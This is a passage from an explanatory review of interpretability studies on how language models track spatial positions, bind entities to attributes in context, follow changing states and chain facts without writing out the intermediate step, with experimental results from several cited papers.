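To find out when the model stopped needing the list of moves, Baumgartner and colleagues set the activations of all the earlier direction words to zero at the input to one layer, leaving the place names and the latest direction intact, and had the model complete loops of 4 to 12 steps. Accuracy was near zero when they did this in the early layers and 100 percent from layer 8 onwards. By layer 8, the model had evidently moved the information it needed out of the direction words, most likely to the place names, where the probes had found the coordinates.

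The model needed much less processing for two-step loops, which go out one step and come straight back. Accuracy was already 65 percent when the researchers blanked the directions at layer 1, and 100 percent when they blanked them at layer 2. Several heads in layer 1 attended to the place before the current one, which is the right answer when the walk reverses.

The researchers also transferred the output of layer 1's attention from the latest direction word in one walk to the same position in a second walk. In 97.4 percent of trials, the model moved in the transferred direction from the current place in the second walk. In 2.2 percent, it named the place that came next in the first walk. So at this stage the activations mostly encoded a move such as "go east", which worked from any starting point, much like the combined moves in the table above.

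Neither the probes nor the blanking test changed the coordinates themselves, so the argument for a map is missing a step. If researchers shifted a place's coordinates one square east along the direction the probe reads, and the model then completed loops as if the place had moved, that would be much more direct evidence that the model navigates by those coordinates.

Even so, the study helps us judge the verbal account. The training data contained only four direction words and random names. The model had no words for "second row, third column", so it is very unlikely to have represented the grid as a verbal description. At least in this small world, a transformer can combine moves into positions without having words for those positions.

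### When the training task is to find the shortest path

Baumgartner and colleagues trained two more models to read a walk and then write the shortest path between two places in it. One learned from walks that visited all 16 places exactly once. It always found the shortest path in walks of this form, but it scored 0 percent on walks of any other length. On larger grids, it found only 3.6 percent of the paths that ran straight from one edge to the other. The model had nearly identical activations for places that mirrored each other across the grid's horizontal midline. This may have worked for the training walks, but it loses information that a map would keep.

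The other model was a copy of this one, trained further on random walks of 10 to 50 steps. It then scored above 97 percent on walks of those lengths. It averaged 42 percent on five-by-five grids and 17 percent on six-by-six grids, so it generalised better than the model it came from but much worse than the random-walk model.

When the researchers blanked the direction words in these two models, accuracy recovered gradually with depth, with no sudden jump at any layer. Both models depended on the direction words to some extent through all 12 layers. The extra training had made the second model more flexible but had not removed this dependence.

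Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that exploring encourages a model to build a map, while training towards a goal encourages shortcuts, but their comparison doesn't isolate that cause. The random-walk model got feedback on every token of its 120-step walks, while the other two got it only on the paths they wrote, which averaged about four places. Sparse feedback also makes models worse at tracking shuffles, so it could explain some of the difference. The blanking tests also used different tasks, with loops for the random-walk model and shortest paths for the others.

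### Directions in general-purpose models

Models trained on ordinary text can also follow short routes without writing anything down first. Yamada, Bao and colleagues (*Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models*, 2023) gave models descriptions of walks through a grid with a different object at each place. Each walk ended at a place visited earlier, and the model had to name the object there without explaining its answer. On a three-by-three grid, GPT-4 was right 71 percent of the time after eight steps, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Across all the layouts they analysed, each extra step lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 29 percent.

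GPT-4 scored 66 percent when the researchers rotated the square grid by 45 degrees, almost as well as on the original grid, but it did worse than guessing on a hexagonal grid. Yamada and colleagues point out that tables and city grids are common in training data and hexagons are not. If that explains the difference, GPT-4 had learned something specific to square grids rather than a general method for adding up moves.

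*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of general-purpose models with 7 to 8 billion parameters as they solve three kinds of problem in English, Chinese and Arabic. The first gave a chain of relations, such as "B is left of A", and asked how two distant items were related. The second gave a starting direction and a series of turns. The third gave a starting point and a series of operations, such as moving, rotating or reflecting it. The models had to choose from four options with a single token, so they could not write out any steps.

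In English, the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 62 percent on positions, 49 percent on relations and 28 percent on turns, where guessing would give 25 percent. Llama-3-8B scored between 0 and 4 percent on everything. Guessing would do much better, so the model was probably failing to answer in the required form, and its scores are not a useful measure of spatial ability.

Probes could partly recover the relations and positions from Qwen's activations. They were most accurate in the middle to later layers, and their accuracy fell sharply towards the end. For relations, R² peaked at 0.37 in layer 19. For positions, the paper gives a peak of about 0.25 in one place and 0.40 in another. Both figures are far below the 0.93 for the grid-trained model, though Qwen's task used three-dimensional positions and more varied operations. For turns, R² was close to zero in every layer.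 Some of the layer numbers need checking, because the paper puts the best layer for the base version of Qwen at 31, and that model has only 28 layers.

Two interventions suggest that Qwen uses some of this information. When An and colleagues replaced activations in the middle layers with activations from a problem that differed in one operation, the answers shifted towards the altered position. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and small in the final layers.

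They also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy by 14.5 percent on positions and 29 percent on turns. The result for turns is puzzling because the model was already close to guessing on those problems, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

Only 12 to 18 percent of the spatial features for one kind of problem were also spatial features for another, which counts against the idea that these models use a single general-purpose map. The most important features also overlapped little between the three languages, even though spatial information appeared at similar depths in all of them. So the language of the question affects how the model processes space, but this doesn't mean that the model stores positions as words.

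Spatial information fades in Qwen's final layers, which An and colleagues take as a sign that the model integrates it poorly into its decision. The fading alone is weak evidence for this, because once a model has matched a position to option C, its last layers only have to produce the letter. The random-walk model was highly accurate, and its activations also moved away from coordinates in its last layers. Qwen's modest scores are a better reason to think that it makes poor use of the spatial information it represents.

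### Do small models tell us about large ones?

Small models trained on a single task are good for showing what a transformer can learn, because researchers know exactly what such a model has seen and can retrain it under different conditions. But routes are a tiny part of the text a large general model has learned from, and that model has many more layers and many other ways to reach an answer. Baumgartner and colleagues list the small grid and small model among the limits of their study.

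*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares small trained models, general models of up to 7 billion parameters and several leading commercial models on the same family of problems. Each problem lists updates to a set of variables, and the model must give the final values. In the easiest problems, the variables never change. In the next, updates overwrite old values, which is like hearing "you are now at the church" partway through a route. In harder problems, updates add to a variable's existing value, which wraps around at a maximum, much as four right turns bring a walker back to the original heading. In the hardest, updates swap the values of two variables.

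The researchers trained transformers of 275 million parameters on problems with 8 to 256 updates. These models learned fixed and overwritten values within that range but failed on much longer problems. They never fully learned swaps, even at the training lengths. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that similarly small models can learn to follow 100 shuffles. A difference in feedback may explain the conflict, because the benchmark's training examples give only the final values. Recurrent networks, which update a running state as they read each token, handled everything except swaps at every length tested.

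General models of 7 billion parameters scored about 90 percent on overwritten values but did no better than chance on swaps at any length. The commercial models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna) did well on fixed and overwritten values, but fell to chance on the two harder kinds when the problems reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

Larger models can therefore track changes for much longer, but the same kinds of change remain difficult. This fits Qwen's poor results on turns, since tracking a heading is one of the harder kinds. It also gives some reason to use small models to predict which problems will be hard for large ones. It doesn't show that large models combine pairs of moves or build coordinates like those in the grid-trained model.

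High scores don't settle the matter either, such as GPT-5.4's 99 percent on *SnorkelSpatial*, a set of grid problems from the data company Snorkel AI. It would be more informative to look inside large models as they follow changes described in ordinary language. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) begins to do this by examining how general models process objects being put into boxes and taken out again. It notes that earlier studies of the mechanisms for tracking such changes used only toy models.

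### The blue wall

Adding moves together is one way to combine spatial information. People in the human experiments had to do it another way, by using a room's shape together with the colour of a wall. No published study appears to have tested a language model on this problem, or on any other choice between geometry and a landmark.

Contrary to the verbal account, a solver may be able to find the hidden object without forming the phrase "left of the blue wall". The room's shape leaves two possible corners. If the object is next to the blue wall, that also leaves two, and only one corner is in both pairs. The solver could give each corner one point for matching the shape and one for matching the colour, then choose the corner with two points.

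Models do sometimes combine evidence by adding it. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four models a picture and a passage that disagreed, for instance about whether the sky was blue or grey. They blurred the pictures and replaced words in the passages to make each source less reliable. They then predicted each model's preference with the formula

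s = β₁e₁ + β₂e₂ + π.

Here s is the model's preference for the passage's answer over the picture's, in log odds. e₁ and e₂ are the evidence from the passage and the picture, which the researchers measured by showing the model each source alone. The weights β₁ and β₂ allow for a bias towards one source, and π is the model's preference when it has seen neither.

The researchers fitted the weights to cases where at most one source was degraded and tested them on cases where both were. The formula accounted for 80 to 86 percent of the variation in three models' preferences and 69 percent in the fourth's. A rule that followed the more confident source accounted for 45 to 61 percent. Adding a term that let the evidence from one source change the effect of the other made almost no difference.

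Each source in that study pointed to a complete answer, so the model had to settle a disagreement, whereas neither cue in the blue-wall room is enough alone. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) used a task closer to navigation in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*. Models saw a winding path as text, as an image or as both, and estimated the straight-line distance from its start to its end. Most of the nine models did worse with text than with the image. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect with text, which the researchers attribute to step-by-step reasoning that they could not fully switch off, but it used images inefficiently across the study's tasks. Here too, though, both cues described the same quantity.

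In one experiment in *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (2026), an agent explores a building and chooses a room where people should gather. The researchers then swap or remove labels such as "meeting room" while leaving the layout and objects unchanged, to test whether the agent chooses a room by its name or by what it has mapped there. This is different from testing whether the agent can join two spatial cues.

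A closer test would give a model the shape of a room and the colour of one wall, hide which way the model is facing, and check that it can use each cue alone before testing both together. The test would also have to avoid training the model on the task. Lee and Spelke (2010) describe rats that learned with training to use features other than the room's shape, but still headed first for one of the two corners that matched the shape. A model that succeeded only after practising in many rooms would leave the same doubt as the trained rats.

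## How does a model keep several items apart and retrieve the right one?

Suppose a text describes a red door and a blue door at different positions, with a key two squares north of the red door. To locate the key, a model has to retrieve the red door's position and not the blue door's. Researchers use the term binding for keeping track of which position belongs to which door.

A model can learn from its training text that Paris is in France, but a fact such as the red door being three squares east appears only in the prompt. The model has to bind the door to its location as it reads and keep the result in its activations.

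### Tags for things that belong together

In the influential paper *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that a model attaches the same tag, which they call a binding ID, to both members of a pair. In the door problem, the model would add one tag to its activations at "red door" and "three squares east", and a different tag to its activations at "blue door" and "four squares north". When a later sentence mentions the red door, the model would look for the position with the matching tag.

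Their main test used short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. On their account, the activation at "France" is a sum of two vectors:

activation = vector for France + tag for the first pair.

If so, the researchers should be able to change the tag without changing the country. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 texts, then added it to the activation at the first country and subtracted it from the activation at the second. This should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

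In LLaMA-30B, a model from Meta, accuracy fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent. The model was consistently giving the other person's city. If it had only lost the pairing, it would have scored about 50 percent, because there were only two countries to choose from. Switching the tags on the names had the same effect, and switching both sets of tags brought accuracy back to at least 97 percent. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

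The tags also didn't depend on the words' positions. Transformers encode each token's position in the text, and when Feng and Steinhardt altered this information so that the two names appeared to have swapped places, the answers stayed nearly the same. A tag may therefore reflect that a pair came first, but it stays with the item once the model has assigned it.

Tags from one task partly worked in another. In texts with three pairs, accuracy on the capitals task was 88 percent with its own tags, 80 percent with those from a task about fruit, 71 percent with those from one about coloured shapes and 47 percent with those from one about biographies. Guessing would give 33 percent. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model bound items by a different method, so models use tags often but not always.

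A tag joins two items without naming either, unlike a phrase such as "left of the blue wall". The same tag can join a person to a country or a colour to a shape.

### Pointers that look back

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that could take the model from the question to the answer, a step that a shared tag doesn't explain. The model makes two copies of a piece of identifying information. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. Attention matches the pointer with the address and brings the payload forward to the later token.

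This suits a model that reads the facts before the question, because it can store addresses alongside the facts and use those addresses to answer many different questions.

Prakash and colleagues studied stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. Suppose Bob fills his with beer, then Carla fills hers with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes her container holds. On their account, Llama-3-70B marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It uses Carla and her container to look up "second drink", then uses "second drink" to look up "coffee".

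To test this, they ran the model on another story in which Carla came first and her drink was tea. They copied its activation at the last token before the answer into the run on the original story. When they did this after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", so by then the activation already contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer". Beer is the wrong answer in both stories, but it is the first drink in the original. At that depth the activation must have represented something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was reading.

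This is stronger evidence than a shift from one correct answer to another, because it is hard to see why a copied activation would produce "beer" unless it worked as a pointer. The researchers traced the earlier steps the same way. The marks for characters and containers were at the character and container words in layers 20 to 34 and had reached the drink words by layers 33 to 38.

Some stories stated that one character could see what the other was doing. In those stories, the model used a further lookback to bring in information about the character being watched, which changed its answer from "unknown" to the drink. Because the stories had only two characters, Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what this information was. The stories also had only two drinks, so the model never needed marks beyond "first" and "second".

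### Longer lists

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups of items. It found that the models combine order of mention with two other ways of retrieving an item.

In one of their examples, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second text into the run on the first, just before the model retrieved its answer. Each way of retrieving the item would produce a different answer.

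| Way of retrieving the item | What the copied activation would carry | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Order of mention | "the second person" | jam |
| Content | "Ann" | ale |
| Direct pointer | "the word 'pie'" | pie |

Models need the direct pointer because attention runs only backward, from each word to earlier ones. If a text says "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?", the model can't search for a name whose activation contains "tea", because the activation at "Tim" can't include a word that comes later. But the model can store a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea" and retrieve it when "tea" appears in the question.

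An answer of "pie" might just mean that the activation already contained the answer. To check, the researchers changed Ann's food in the second text to cod, which was not in the first text. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the activation at the same layer as before, but it did when they copied it one layer later. So the activation at the earlier layer held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first text.

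When Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, was given 20 groups, order of mention almost completely determined its answer if that order pointed to the start or end of the list. In the middle, order determined only about 20 percent of answers. The others mostly followed content or the direct pointer, or were items near the one order pointed to. The influence of order in the middle declined steadily as the number of groups increased from 3 to 20. Adding filler sentences to make the shorter lists as long as the 20-group list changed little, so the number of groups mattered more than the length of the text.

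These percentages show which signal the model followed when the researchers made the signals disagree, not how often it answered correctly. In ordinary text, all the signals point to the same item. Gemma consistently gave the right answer when the researchers made order of mention agree with one of the other signals.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised how the signals combine in a formula for the score Yᵢ that the model gives to the item in group i:

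Yᵢ = w_P · N(i; p, σ²) + w_L · [i = l] + w_R · [i = r].

Here order of mention picks out group p, content picks out group l, and the direct pointer picks out group r. N is a bell curve centred on p, whose width σ depends on p's position in the list. Each square bracket equals one if the statement inside it is true and zero otherwise. The weights w set the strength of each signal, and w_L and w_R can vary along the list. Content and the direct pointer each support exactly one item, while order of mention supports one item most strongly and its neighbours less.

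The formula's predictions scored an average of 0.95 against Gemma's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that used only the exact order of mention scored 0.44, worse than treating every item as equally likely (0.50). The researchers fitted the formula to the same model and task they tested it on, though it also did well when they refitted it to a Qwen model.

With about 10,000 tokens of filler, content had less influence, and order of mention carried almost no usable information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

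### From words to variables and back

Some rules apply to any items. Given "lamp fish lamp" and "road cup road", most people would continue "tree bell" with "tree", because the third word repeats the first. The words are unrelated, so a solver needs some way to represent the pattern A, B, A independently of the particular words.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3-70B problems made from random tokens arranged in the pattern ABA or ABB. After two examples, the model was right 95 percent of the time. The researchers identified three groups of attention heads that appear to solve the problem in sequence.

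In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the third item in each example with the first two. Their output reflects whether the third item matches the first or the second, and so whether its role is A or B, but not which word it is. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the roles in the examples to predict the role of the missing item. In the later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word with that role in the unfinished example and copy it. This last step resembles the lookup from "second drink" to "coffee".

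To separate roles from words, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "lamp fish lamp" and "fish lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but it plays the role of A in one and B in the other. They then copied activations between the prompts and measured the effect of each copy as

s = (n* − o*) − (n − o),

where n is the model's score for the answer that the other pattern would give, o is its score for the original answer, and the asterisks mark the run with the copied activation. The larger s is, the more the copy moved the model towards the other pattern.

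Roles had an effect in the early layers at the third item of each example and in the middle layers at the end of the prompt. When the researchers instead kept the pattern the same and exchanged the two words in the unfinished example, the effect appeared in later layers at the end of the prompt. The heads also attended to the positions this account predicts, and the first two groups produced similar outputs for items with the same role, whatever the words. Yang and colleagues conclude from these results and from ablations that the three groups are necessary and sufficient for the task.

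### When the pairings change

The pairings in all these experiments stay fixed. If someone swaps the colors of the red and blue doors, a model that still relies on its original tags will go to the wrong place.

Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested whether models can keep track of several items as they change. Their benchmark has three tasks. In LinearWorld, three people in a line swap places, and the model has to say whether one is to the left or right of another. In HandSwap, three people exchange an apple, a banana and an empty hand, and the model has to say what one of them is holding. In Lights, five switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off.

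Each problem has 0 to 10 updates. The table shows the percentage of problems that Llama-3-70B answered correctly, first without and then with an instruction to write out its reasoning.

| Task | Guessing | 0 updates | 1 update | 2 updates | 5 updates | 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearWorld | 50 | 100 / 96 | 82 / 86 | 54 / 88 | 66 / 90 | 52 / 84 |
| HandSwap | 33 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 58 / 72 | 32 / 82 | 24 / 62 |
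| Lights | 50 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 100 | 90 / 98 | 88 / 98 | 68 / 98 |

Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so differences of about 10 points may be chance, but the overall pattern is clear. Without written steps, the model could read off the starting arrangement but was close to guessing after a few swaps. Written steps helped a great deal, though not always. GPT-3.5 was near chance on HandSwap from about three updates onwards with or without them.

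Lights was easier for Llama, probably because a switch sets a light to on or off whatever its current state, so the model only has to find the last switch that affected the room, whereas the result of a swap depends on what each person was holding just before it. Models also did better in a version of LinearWorld where people moved by a number of units instead of swapping, often by adding up one person's moves separately from everyone else's. Both results fit the earlier evidence that overwriting and adding are easier for transformers than swapping.

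GPT-4o scored at least 90 percent at every number of updates, with or without the instruction to reason. But even without the instruction, its answers grew longer with the number of updates (r = 0.85, compared with 0.91 with the instruction). It was probably writing out steps anyway, so its scores are weak evidence of how well it can follow swaps internally. All the models Rezaee and colleagues tested are now old, and more recent commercial models can follow much longer sequences of changes.

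### Do models have variables?

A variable in a computer program is a named place that can hold any value, and the program applies the same operations whatever the value is. Yang and colleagues argue that language models have learned something similar, and that their findings point towards a resolution of the long debate between symbolic and neural-network theories of thought. Sceptics think models rely instead on approximate statistical patterns tied to particular words and contexts.

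The best evidence that models use variables is that they can reuse the same code with different contents. Tags from one task work in others, and the role of A looks much the same whichever word fills it. The "beer" result also shows a model following a reference to a value instead of carrying the value itself.

Other findings fit the sceptical view better. The models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied seem to confuse neighbouring places in a list, such as the sixth and seventh, in a way that a program would not. Feng and Steinhardt found that tags lie in a continuous space, where many blends of two tags also work as tags. When they gave two pairs tags that were close together, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, the same as guessing. If the tags for the middle of a long list are crowded together, that would explain why the models mistakenly pick nearby items, and it may be related to the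 interference between similar items that psychologists find in memory tests.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) asked when a network learns codes for a word's role that don't depend on the word itself. They trained models the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They then replaced the average activation for one role with the average for the other and measured how often the model switched to the other pattern's answer, which they call the flip rate. A high flip rate suggests that the model uses such a code.

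The flip rate rose sharply with the variety of the training data. It was 0 percent with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5 percent with 100 and close to 100 percent with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate from 5 to 95 percent. The models trained with 100 tokens and two patterns still solved new problems of the kind they had trained on, so a correct answer doesn't show that a model is using variables.

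In another experiment, Li and Webb made some tokens appear only as A during training and others only as B, then reversed these roles in the test. When every token had a fixed role, models with a vocabulary of 100 failed the reversed test, which suggests that they had learned which tokens go where. Models with larger vocabularies passed. Small-vocabulary models also developed high flip rates if training continued long after they had mastered the task.

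The design of the network mattered much less. Even a plain multi-layer perceptron with no attention reached a flip rate of 100 percent. A second task, matching people with their attributes, gave similar results, with flip rates of 100 percent for both kinds of network. If these results hold for large models, they may use variables for some tasks and not others, because their training text is far more varied in some areas than in others.

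The transformers that Li and Webb trained developed symbol abstraction heads like those Yang and colleagues found in Llama, but applied the rule without symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. When there are only two patterns, a high flip rate is fairly weak evidence of a variable, because an internal switch between "repeat the first word" and "repeat the second" would also produce it. A harder test would be to take a role from one pattern and see whether the model can use it in a pattern it has never encountered.

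## Can a model chain facts without writing down the middle step?

Many questions require a model to combine facts it learned in training, whereas moves, pairings and swaps all come from the prompt. The simplest case is a two-hop question, r₂(r₁(e₀)), where e₀ is an entity (a person, place or thing) and r₁ and r₂ are relations that each lead from one entity to another.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "the spouse of the performer of Imagine". The song is e₀, and r₁ ("the performer of") leads from it to John Lennon. Applying r₂ ("the spouse of") to Lennon gives Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the intermediate result that links the two facts. A question with k hops has k − 1 bridge entities.

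A model that first writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" splits the question into two easy ones. If it has to answer immediately, it must identify Lennon and use that intermediate answer within its activations, which researchers call latent reasoning.

### Two lookups in the right order

Transformers seem to store each fact mostly in the MLPs of a few neighbouring layers. If layer 20 supplies the performer of "Imagine" and layer 10 supplies Lennon's spouse, the model identifies Lennon only after the layer needed for the second lookup has already run.

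In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) reason that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, the two facts would be in a usable order about half the time. A model with no other difficulty would then answer about half of all two-hop questions correctly. It should do better than that, because it may store some facts in more than one place.

In "Hopping Too Late", Biran and colleagues looked for the two lookups inside trained models. Their tools included Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a different prompt that gets the model to describe what the activation represents. If the model starts writing about John Lennon, the activation probably represented him. They found that models identify the bridge entity, the answer to the first lookup, in early layers and begin the second lookup only in later layers. If the bridge entity is identified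 too late, the remaining layers may not contain the second fact.

In back-patching, researchers take an activation from a later layer and insert it at an earlier one, so that the model can process it again. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, reports that this corrected errors that came from finding the bridge entity too late. In those cases the model had the knowledge it needed but too few layers left to use it. Timing doesn't explain every failure, though, because the survey also describes Llama-2 models that reliably recalled the bridge entity but often still didn't apply the second fact to it.

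### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the two-hop prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They broke the model's activations into features linked to particular concepts and graphed which features influenced which others. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model inferred internally that Dallas is in Texas, then combined "Texas" with another feature, "say a capital", to reach "Austin".

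To check that "Texas" mattered, the researchers replaced its features with those for another place, and the model's answer changed to that place's capital. This is good evidence that the model was using "Texas" to find the capital, since the swap would not have changed the answer if the model had linked Dallas directly to Austin.

Balesni and colleagues note that the same research found shortcut paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku alongside the two-hop ones, so the example doesn't show that the model always works this way. A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains that the graphs leave out the computations in attention. They can therefore show that one feature influenced another at a different word, but not why attention connected the two words.

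### Right answers without a chain

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without finding the bridge entity. Many documents mention "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together, so a model may associate them directly. The whole question and its answer may also appear in its training text.

Pan and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Sohee Yang and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer through direct associations. Accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three. Patchscopes revealed the bridge entity in the activations when the model was chaining facts, but not when it was taking a shortcut.

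A test that uses real facts therefore needs several precautions. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) takes facts from Wikidata, a public database, and chains up to six of them into questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" The researchers discarded any chain in which Wikidata directly links two entities that aren't neighbours in the chain, and any in which one entity's name contains the name of a later entity. They scored a model on a chain only if the model could answer every single-hop question in that chain.

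With their reasoning modes off, three recent open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered only 37 to 64 percent of two-hop questions correctly from memory. On questions with four or more hops, they never got more than 12 percent right. *Omanic* (2026) found a similar gap on different questions. Models that answered every single-hop question correctly were right about 60 percent of the time when they had to answer the multi-hop question directly.

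The same three models did much better when the facts were in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name, so the models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in 16 decoy chains that used the same relations. All three models scored 100 percent at two hops and at least 94 percent at three, but only 4 to 29 percent at six. With real names, they scored 36 to 71 percent at six hops. The models could then draw on memory as well as the prompt, but they may also have guessed which people and places belong together.

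Having the facts in the prompt isn't always enough. When Detkov and colleagues listed the links in a random network of 50 to 60 points, the models could name a point one step from a given start 99 to 100 percent of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. A random guess at a point two steps away in such a network would be right about one time in seven, so the weakest model did no better than guessing. Unlike a chain of facts, which has one correct entity at each step, the network requires a model to consider all the start's neighbours, follow the links from one of them, and reject any point that is also linked directly to the start.

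Smaller models can struggle even with a single chain. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, stated that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. The transformers were right about 50 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three years. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of this advantage. The perfect two-hop scores of recent open models therefore seem to depend on much more training, larger size or both.

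### Answers that appear before the bridge

The description of multi-hop reasoning as one lookup after another becomes less accurate when a question has more than one bridge entity. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on questions with two to four hops, including only those that the model had answered correctly and whose single-hop facts it also knew. They recorded the earliest layer at which Patchscopes could find each entity. The table gives the averages for Llama 3-8B, which has 32 layers.

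| Question | First bridge entity, at the name of the starting entity | Answer, at the last word of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three hops | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 |

In two-hop questions, the answer appears well after the bridge entity, as Biran and colleagues' account predicts. But in four-hop questions, it appears slightly before the first of the three bridge entities, which could not happen if the model looked up each fact in turn.

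Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including some from late in the chain, and that attention in the deeper layers then selects the answer. They compare the early recall to intuition.

Their other results make this less surprising. In the older model they tested, GPT-J-6B, the answers to four-hop questions appeared at layer 9.5 on average, well after the first bridge entity at layer 5.4. That answer average comes from only 42 questions. They also corrupted activations at different words and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting the early layers at the end of the question did more damage than corrupting them at the starting entity, and the difference grew with the number of hops. In Llama, corrupting the early layers at the end of the question did much less damage. So although the answer was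 readable early in Llama, the model doesn't seem to have relied on it much at that stage.

Shortcuts may account for some of the early answers. In Liu and colleagues' counts, Llama correctly answered 41 percent of the four-hop questions for which it knew every fact in the chain. The larger and more recent models that Detkov and colleagues tested answered at most 12 percent correctly on chains with the direct links removed. The questions differ in other ways, but an older model with 8 billion parameters is unlikely to be so much better at chaining. It probably reached many of its answers by association, which doesn't require identifying the bridge entities first.

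### Fictional facts

Fictional facts can rule out memorised answers more thoroughly than any filter. Balesni and colleagues invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on them. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from ordinary text. The two facts in each pair appeared in separate documents, in 30 different wordings.

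For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") with its answer, both with and without the middle step written out, so that the models could learn to chain facts. For the other 243, the data included only the separate facts, and the researchers tested the models on the two-hop questions for these 243.

The models recalled the separate facts perfectly. They generally answered the two-hop questions well when they wrote out the middle step, but performed at chance when they didn't. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure hadn't made even partial progress, since they gave the correct city no higher probability than a random city from another question.

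Balesni and colleagues tried to make Llama do the lookups in the right order by training the first fact in each chain into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24. The model still failed, so "hopping too late" can't be the whole explanation for this failure.

They also changed what the model was rewarded for in training. To the usual measure of error they added a second term:

L = L_LM + c · L_aux.

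L_LM is the ordinary error in predicting text. L_aux is large when the activation at one chosen layer, taken at the words that describe the bridge entity, does not point to that entity. The constant c sets the weight of L_aux. The model learned to represent Hay on the training questions, but it didn't do the same for bridge entities in new questions. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether a model that did represent the bridge entity would have used it.

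Balesni and colleagues warn against concluding from these results alone that models can't combine facts they learned separately. They point out that Llama could answer some of the two-hop questions when both facts had appeared in the same training document, and also when both were in the prompt among ten unrelated chains.

The success with shared documents is weak evidence of chaining. If "Russ" and "Showing" always appear in the same document, the model can learn to go straight from one to the other. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves.

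Their strongest evidence comes from questions that combine a fictional fact with a real one. For example, they taught Llama that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that language or when it was released. No document could have contained the answer, because Nadia doesn't exist. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered correctly about 20 percent of the time without writing out any steps, compared with almost zero when both facts were fictional. It could recall only about 65 percent of the real facts, so it chained roughly a third of the pairs whose real fact it could recall.

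Latent two-hop reasoning is therefore possible for these models but unreliable. Balesni and colleagues conclude that researchers may mistake memorised answers for reasoning if they test with real facts, and may miss an ability that models have if they use only fictional ones. The team was surprised that one real fact made such a difference, but did not establish why.

### Why knowing both facts is not enough

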